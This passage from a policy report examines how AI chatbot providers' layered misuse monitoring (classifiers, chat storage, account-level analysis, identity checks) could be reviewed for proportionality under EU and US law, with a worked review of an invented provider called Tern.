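A company may cover several similar operations in one assessment, so a single assessment could cover much of the monitoring system. But the company can also write separate assessments for the classifier, ID checks and account-level analysis, and find each proportionate on its own. Roßnagel and colleagues criticised the impact assessments they surveyed because each examined only a single measure.

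The company carries out the assessment and need not publish it. If it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting the processing. The regulator can fine a company that fails to do a required assessment up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or ban the processing. A regulator could use its right to demand information to ask for one inventory of all the layers along with the separate assessments.

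The EU's Digital Services Act has a broader test for the largest online platforms and search engines. Every year they must assess "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to private life, data protection and free expression. They must consider how their own content moderation and data practices contribute to those risks, and take particular account of fundamental rights when they choose countermeasures. An outside auditor checks their compliance every year, and the companies publish the assessment and the audit with sensitive details removed. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

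This comes much closer to a whole-system review because the same assessment must consider both the misuse and the measures against it. But it does not require anyone to calculate a combined burden, so a company could mention privacy separately in a paragraph on each tool. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service, or part of it, as a very large platform or search engine, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU.

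The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, concerns the models more than their users. Companies that sign its safety chapter describe how they will assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and report to the EU's AI Office. Its suggested safeguards include monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and it mentions privacy-preserving logging as one way to watch how models behave after release. But it has no separate step in which signatories weigh the loss of privacy from their safeguards against the harm those safeguards prevent. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have duties under the AI Act, the law behind the code.

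### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

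The Californian law requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they reduce catastrophic risk, but not how much privacy users lose to their safeguards. An auditor who checks a company against such a framework could find that it runs every layer of monitoring it promised, but would have no reason to ask whether it runs too many.

| Instrument | Can it cover the whole stack? | Who carries it out? | Is it published? | Possible consequences of failure |
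|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR impact assessment | Yes, but the company can split it by layer | The company | Not required | Fine of up to 2% of turnover or €10 million; limits or a ban on the processing |
| Digital Services Act risk assessment | Mostly, if the EU designates the service | The company, with a yearly outside audit | Yes, with redactions | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| EU code of practice | Only as protection against severe risks | The company, reporting to the AI Office | Summaries where necessary | None for not signing; AI Act fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
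| State frontier AI laws | Only as protection against catastrophic risks | The company; also outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Frameworks, with redactions in California | Fines of up to $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York |

### Whether safety laws lead to more monitoring

None of these safety rules requires a company to read everyone's chats, but they could indirectly increase or reduce monitoring.

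A duty to report incidents may encourage a company to look for them, since it would be embarrassed if a journalist found one first. But de Mello Barreto warns that a company that must report only what it discovers may prefer not to look, or may move to technology that prevents it from looking, such as models that run on users' own devices. Many of the incidents covered by the Californian law, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, have little to do with what ordinary users type.

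The duty to follow a published framework probably has a stronger effect on the stack. Suppose a provider writes in its framework that it stores chats for 30 days to detect attempts to build weapons. If it later finds that seven days is enough, it has to change the framework, and California requires it to publish a justification for any material change. This requirement is a reasonable protection against companies quietly abandoning their promises, but it also makes a monitoring layer harder to remove. No rule in the framework makes it equally hard to keep a layer that has stopped catching anything.

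A modest amendment would correct this. It could require developers to state, for each listed safeguard that monitors users, what data it collects, what less intrusive option they considered, and when they will next check whether it is still needed.

De Mello Barreto proposes rules specifically for AI companies, which would apply if governments required them to monitor for catastrophic misuse. Software would scan only for defined signs of dangers such as biological weapons. Companies could not send unflagged conversations to the authorities in bulk, and would have to delete collected data after a set period unless a warrant preserved it. Police could not use the data for other purposes, and users could sue over improper access. Independent boards would examine patterns of monitoring to prevent it from spreading to new uses.

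Such a board could plausibly become a whole-system reviewer. As proposed, though, it would supervise monitoring that the government had ordered and watch for expansion beyond what the law had already approved. The board could find nothing wrong with the required monitoring even if a company's voluntary monitoring made the total excessive.

### Comparing the possible reviewers

An internal team has by far the best access. It can read the logs, rerun old cases with a monitoring layer removed and finish within days. Its weakness is a lack of independence, so the reviewers should at least work outside the safety team and report to the board.

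Internal reviewers may also soften their findings. The CETaS researchers cite a British tribunal's ruling on the domestic intelligence service's handling of data, which held that describing failures as a risk did not excuse actual breaches of the law. If a provider's reviewers discover that it keeps chats longer than its own policy allows, they should have the chats deleted instead of slightly lowering the storage layer's score.

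An outside auditor is more independent but sees only what the contract allows and is paid by the company. The Digital Services Act limits this conflict of interest by forbidding fees that depend on the result and by barring auditors who have recently sold the company other related services. Auditors are also used to checking a company against a standard, and no accepted standard defines how much combined monitoring is too much. They could still verify the facts a judgement depends on, such as whether the inventory is complete, whether deletion works and how many flagged users turned out to be innocent.

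A whole-system review depends more on a clear legal duty to answer than on the reviewer's official standing. Regulators have formal power to demand documents, but OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce information. The intelligence services told the German researchers nothing, because a commission from two ministries gave the researchers no power to require answers.

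Regulators also tend to understand only half of the subject. A privacy authority is well placed to judge what stored chats reveal, but it may know little about how attackers spread a plan over several accounts. An AI safety office may understand those tactics but know little about what the chats reveal. Either could find the combined monitoring satisfactory or excessive because it underestimated the side it knew less about, so a serious review would need staff from both.

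Courts are the most independent reviewers and can force both sides to produce evidence, but they are slow and act only when someone sues. The BVerfG ruled on Uzun's case more than nine years after police put the GPS receiver in the car, and a provider could replace its monitoring stack several times in that period. A court also reviews the stack through one person's complaint, which suits a user who lost an account after a false flag but not a small burden on each of millions of users.

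The most workable arrangement divides the job among the company, an outside auditor and a small panel. The company keeps the inventory up to date and reviews the stack whenever it adds a layer. The auditor checks the inventory and the error rates once a year. The panel reads the company's reviews and the audits, then recommends what to keep, change or remove. Following the example of the Ethics Council, the company could choose half of the panel's members, and a privacy regulator or consumer groups could choose the rest. Someone on the panel would then consider the interests of people like the chemistry teacher, who had no part in big business customers' negotiations with Anthropic over storage. Regulators and courts could still step in if the company hides something or ignores the panel without a good reason.

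Small companies could not afford a review on this scale. A start-up with one classifier and no stored chats hardly needs a panel, and a two-page inventory would probably be enough. The requirements should grow with the number of users and with how much the monitoring layers reveal when combined.

### Would a full inventory help abusers?

Someone who knows exactly how a provider detects misuse can try to evade detection, for example by spreading requests over a longer period than the provider keeps chats. A list of the signals that trigger an ID check would be even more useful to an attacker.

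But companies already publish much of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose several of their storage periods and say they use classifiers and examine patterns across accounts. Collecting these facts on one page saves attackers and ordinary users alike an afternoon of reading, which ordinary users are much less likely to do themselves.

The inventory can have a public version that answers the basic questions about each layer in general terms, and a confidential version for auditors and regulators that adds thresholds, exact signals and known blind spots. Lawmakers have already accepted this arrangement for other safety documents. Under California's law, a developer may remove details from its published framework to protect public safety or its own security. It must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of material it removed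 and why. The Digital Services Act has a similar rule and requires companies to give the authorities the complete reports.

Companies could overuse redaction, since almost any fact about monitoring might help somebody evade it. The auditor should therefore check the redactions too. A company could easily defend hiding the threshold of a classifier for chemical weapons, but would find it harder to justify withholding the number of people who had to show a passport, because an attacker can do very little with that total.

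The confidential version would be a target for thieves because it would show every gap in the defences. The provider can reduce this risk by keeping it on a separate system and giving auditors supervised access instead of copies. The confidential version does not need to contain any user's data.

### Would review delay urgent safeguards?

In 2023 the German interior ministers complained, in essence, that officials were working on the surveillance calculus while children were being abused. But the calculus was a poor explanation for the lack of a data retention law, because the researchers had not yet started. The disagreement was about which measure to adopt, as the justice ministry had announced a different one, known as quick freeze, under which companies preserve particular data on request.

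Delay can still be a problem for an AI provider. Suppose users start sharing a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin. Under the GDPR, a regulator consulted about a high-risk measure can take eight weeks to respond and may extend that by six. If the provider had to wait for the response before blocking the prompt, users could keep getting the instructions for 14 weeks.

Review does not have to delay urgent safeguards, because many of them add little to the privacy burden. A filter that recognises the prompt, refuses to answer and stores nothing could go live that evening. If the provider also needs to keep conversations to find out who has used the prompt, it can start at once, store only the chats that contain it, and send the reviewers a one-page notice on Monday. The measure would expire after, say, 30 days unless the reviewers approved an extension.

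An exception like this can make the rule meaningless if the provider calls every new layer urgent. Reviewers can watch for this by publishing how many layers started as emergency measures and how many of those are still running a year later. They should also refuse to treat a measure as urgent if the provider had known about the problem for months. If they later reject an emergency measure, they should require the provider to delete the data collected under it.

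Most additions to a stack are not urgent. A provider usually plans an identity programme or a new storage rule well in advance, because it has to hire outside firms, write help pages and change its terms. Reviewers can work during the weeks this takes without causing delays, if they see the plan before the provider signs the contracts.

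## A worked review of a hypothetical provider

Tern is an invented company that runs a consumer chatbot. Its three million users each send about one message a day. Every figure about Tern is made up, including the ratings, so the results show how a whole-system review works and are not evidence about any real company.

The inventory lists four layers. Content classifiers read every message and keep nothing except a flag when they find something. Tern stores all chats for 30 days. Software examines every account once a day for patterns of misuse. About 1,000 users a year have to show ID. Of these, 400 asked for restricted capabilities or had a serious flag, and Tern picked the other 600 for routine checks.

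### Scoring the four layers

The reviewers use the German formula, with severity (S) and safeguards (M) each rated from 1 to 10. Frequency (F) is scored on the simple logarithmic scale, where a thousand uses a year scores 4 and a billion scores 10. Tern's users send about 1.1 billion messages a year, so the classifiers and the storage both score 10. Account-level analysis also scores 10, because examining three million accounts every day adds up to about 1.1 billion examinations a year.

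Score = (S − S × 0.15 × M / 10) × F

For storage, S is 6 and M is 4. The safeguards remove 0.15 × 4 / 10, or 6%, of the severity, which leaves an intensity of 5.64. Multiplying by 10 gives 56.4.

| Layer | S | M | F | Intensity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on every message | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.625 | 46.25 |
| 30-day storage | 6 | 4 | 10 | 5.64 | 56.4 |
| Account-level analysis of everyone | 7 | 4 | 10 | 6.58 | 65.8 |
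| Identity checks for some users | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6.475 | 25.9 |
| Total | | | | | 194.35 |

Since the scale has no agreed limit, the reviewers can use this total only to compare the present stack with other versions.

### Comparing two changes

Tern's safety team proposes requiring someone outside the team to approve each request to open a stored chat, and telling the user afterwards. The reviewers think this would raise the safeguards rating from 4 to 8. The intensity of storage would then fall to 6 − 6 × 0.12 = 5.28, and its score would fall by 3.6 points to 52.8.

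Tern's privacy team proposes limiting account-level analysis to accounts that a classifier has already flagged for serious harm. There are about 1,000 of these a year, and the software would analyse each one once. The intensity stays at 6.58, but F drops from 10 to 4, so the score falls by 39.48 points, from 65.8 to 26.32. That is about 11 times the reduction from the better safeguards.

Even perfect safeguards on all four layers would reduce Tern's total by only 17.55 points, less than half the reduction from the narrower analysis.

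### Whether reach should matter this much

There is a good case for giving a provider credit for monitoring fewer people. *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model* points out that a German's risk of a covert police search of their computer is virtually zero, whereas the constant monitoring of financial data affects almost everyone. Focusing only on the most intrusive powers misses this wider effect. Safeguards can also fail, for example if a manager approves every request without reading it, but if Tern never analyses an account, it has no conclusions about that person to protect.

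A decision in New Zealand supports the opposite conclusion. In 2024 a supermarket company, Foodstuffs North Island, tested face recognition in 25 shops and scanned more than 225.9 million faces, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* found the intrusion high because the system collected the face of everyone who came in, but concluded that the safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The German formula's 15% cap leaves little room for such a reduction.

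The two can be reconciled if the trial would have only slightly exceeded the acceptable limit without its safeguards. The commissioner also had evidence of a benefit, which the formula leaves out. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* describes the trial as effective, especially in reducing serious violent incidents. Still, a reviewer who relied on the formula alone would probably have told the company to scan fewer people and paid little attention to how it handled the scans.

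The formula also favours the average user over the flagged one. Suppose the chemistry teacher uses Tern and a classifier flags her port-scanning script as serious. Limiting account-level analysis to flagged accounts would not help her, because hers is flagged, but better safeguards on her stored chats would help a little. Under that limit, people whose lawful work resembles misuse would bear nearly all of the burden of account-level analysis. Tern can make both changes, and her case is a reason to include the safeguards even though they save only 3.6 points.

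### Does the ranking survive other weights?

The reviewers repeat the comparison under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Saved by better safeguards | Saved by narrower analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings and weights | 3.6 | 39.48 |
| Perfect safeguards remove 50% of severity, not 15% | 12 | 33.6 |
| Perfect safeguards remove 100% of severity | 24 | 25.2 |
| Severity is 9 for storage and 4 for account-level analysis | 5.4 | 22.56 |
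| F counts people affected, not uses | 2.7 | 22.9 |
| F left out, so that only intensity counts | 0.36 | 0 |

The ranking stays the same under every change except the last. The narrower analysis would still rank slightly ahead even if perfect safeguards could cancel an intrusion completely.

The narrower analysis comes out better mainly because the formula multiplies by F, and changing the weights can't test whether that multiplication is right. The last row does test it, and the ranking reverses. That row describes the position of someone like the teacher, whom both versions of the analysis cover. The reviewers can therefore be confident that narrowing the analysis does more for Tern's users as a whole, but not that it does more for each of them.

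The check on F also shows how a provider could cheat. If Tern analysed every account weekly instead of daily, F would fall from 10 to about 9.2 and the score would fall by about 5 points, which is more than the reduction from better safeguards. But Tern stores chats for 30 days, so a weekly run would still cover every chat. Counting people instead of uses removes this loophole, because the weekly run reaches the same three million people.

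### What the total leaves out

The total leaves out linkage. When a user shows her passport, Tern can put a verified name on the last 30 days of her chats. Snap identified a similar problem when it assessed My AI, the chatbot in its messaging app Snapchat. According to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), Snap recognised that a user's rough location could help to identify them when combined with what they had asked.

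Raising a severity rating doesn't capture this linkage well. If the reviewers rated identity checks at 10 instead of 7, the total would rise by only 11.1 points, because so few people go through one. They therefore describe the linkage in words, noting that it affects about 1,000 people a year, covers up to 30 days of each person's past chats, and involves an investigations team that can open both records. They also ask Tern to keep the identity documents in a separate system that shares with the chat service only whether a user has passed.

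The total also omits deterred use. When Tern introduced account-level analysis, it notified a randomly chosen half of its users and began analysing their accounts two months before it did the same for the rest. Those users asked 3% fewer health questions than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from no change to a 6% drop. The reviewers can't assume that narrowing the analysis will bring these questions back, because someone who once read that Tern analyses accounts may never hear that it has mostly stopped. The reviewers therefore record the return of these questions as a possible benefit and leave it out of the decision until Tern has measured it.

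Finally, the narrower analysis will miss some misuse. Tern's investigators confirmed 40 serious cases in the past year. When they replay these cases with the analysis limited to flagged accounts, they miss three, because no message in those three set off a serious flag. That is 7.5% of the cases, but with a sample this small, the true share could be from about 2% to 20%, even if the cases are representative.

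Tern will also find it harder to learn what it is missing. It could analyse a random 1% of accounts as a check, but the sample would have only about a 3% chance of including any of three such offenders. In practice, Tern would depend on outsiders to report these cases.

### How two reviewers could disagree

Two of the three missed cases were frauds that cost their victims £90,000 in total. In the third, a man spent several weeks using the chatbot to work out where his former partner had moved.

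One reviewer would narrow the analysis. Tern examines three million people every day to find three cases a year that nothing else catches. It can also infer more about people's private lives from this layer than from any of the other three. She thinks banks are better placed to stop the frauds, and although she takes the third case seriously, she doesn't think it justifies analysing everyone.

The other reviewer accepts all the scores and would keep the analysis. He notes that the man in the third case might have killed his former partner, and that the true miss rate could be as high as one in five, which would mean eight cases a year like these instead of three. He also thinks most users lose little when software looks at their accounts and no employee reads anything. He would have the software search everyone's accounts only for signs of violence or stalking and drop the search for fraud.

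More data could show how many cases the narrower analysis misses, but not how to weigh a grave danger to one person against a small intrusion on millions, or which side should get the benefit of the doubt while the numbers are uncertain.

Real reviewers have split in much the same way. Between 2018 and 2021, the Australian hardware chain Bunnings compared shoppers' faces with a database of people it considered high-risk. The country's privacy commissioner decided in 2024 that this broke the law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* explains that the commissioner accepted the technology could reduce violence and theft but found its use on thousands of people disproportionate. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology* reports that a tribunal reversed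 that part of the decision in 2026. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* notes that the tribunal kept the commissioner's framework but disagreed about the facts.

The tribunal did agree that Bunnings had failed to tell its customers properly. According to the OAIC, the commissioner's office, it also found that the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment. So a company may be at fault for not documenting its assessment even if it wins the argument about proportionality. OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* adds that the law's safeguards apply even when a system keeps biometric data for milliseconds. Tern's reviewers have a similar reason to include the classifiers, although these store almost nothing.

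### The written decision

Tern's five-member review panel votes four to one for the narrower analysis. In its decision, dated 14 December 2026, the panel gives a reason for each layer and identifies what that reason is based on.

| Layer | Decision | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Keep | They flagged 37 of the 40 serious cases, and the narrower analysis depends on their flags | Measured |
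| 30-day storage | Keep, with outside approval and notice to users | Investigators need the earlier chats of a flagged account | Need for some storage measured; 30 days is a guess |
| Account-level analysis | Narrow to accounts with a serious flag | Nearly three million people are no longer analysed, at a cost of about 3 in 40 serious cases | Cost measured, but imprecisely; the weighing is a judgement |
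| Identity checks | Keep for restricted capabilities and serious flags; drop the routine checks | The 600 routine checks found no serious case that the other layers missed | Measured over one year |

These changes reduce the total by about 23%, from 194.35 to 148.69. Dropping the routine checks accounts for only 2.6 points of the reduction, though it spares 600 people a year from handing over a passport. The panel would have dropped the checks whatever the score, because they added nothing.

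The decision includes the dissent of the fifth member, who would have kept analysing all accounts for signs of violence or stalking. The panel records that a single death could prove that member right.

The next review is due on 14 June 2027. By then Tern must replay its cases with chats stored for 7 and 14 days, because the argument for storage is now weaker. Once the analysis is limited to flagged accounts, Tern is keeping three million people's chats mainly so that investigators can look back through about 1,000 of them. If the panel hasn't renewed the 30-day storage period by the review date, the period drops to seven days.

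Any of the following would reopen the decision sooner.

- Someone outside Tern reports a case of serious physical harm, and a replay shows that analysing all accounts would probably have caught it.
- The number of accounts with a serious flag passes 2,000 a year, which would mean that the narrow layer is growing back into a broad one.
- Tern wants to add a layer, link identity documents to chats or use stored chats for a new purpose.
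- A court orders Tern to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete.

### Signs of a badly done review

A review can reach a debatable result and still be sound. The ICO cites an English court ruling that an assessment requires reasonable judgement based on reasonable enquiry. An assessment fails if the organisation started from something demonstrably false or if its approach was "clearly lacking".

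Snap wrote four versions of its risk assessment for My AI between February and May 2023, and in October the regulator provisionally found that they broke the law. Snap had rated the likelihood and severity of each risk in single words, without explanation, and had discussed no alternative measures. The fifth version, in November, described seven risks. For each one, Snap explained its ratings, what it had done to reduce the risk, how much risk remained, and which other measures it had rejected and why.

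The regulator accepted the fifth version without endorsing its conclusions. One conclusion was that people would probably be more cautious with My AI than with older online services, which is doubtful given how much many users tell chatbots. A well-documented review can still be wrong, but the documentation lets readers find the errors.

Several signs suggest that nobody did the work properly.

- The ratings come without reasons, so a reader who disagrees can't tell which fact or judgement to challenge.
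- The review scores only the present stack and compares it with no leaner version.
- The company finishes it too late to change anything. Snap dated its first version three days before it launched My AI to paying subscribers.
- The document contains an alarming result that nobody acted on. All four early versions recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17. Snap later told the regulator that this was a mistake, and the regulator accepted the explanation, but the mistake had survived three revisions.
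- The total falls although nothing changes for users, as it would if Tern ran the same analysis weekly.
- Every uncertain number leans the same way, for example when the reviewers use the top of the range for missed misuse and the bottom of the range for deterred questions.
- The team that runs a layer supplies the only estimate of what the layer catches, and the reviewers never see the cases.
- After several reviews, the company has never narrowed or removed a layer.
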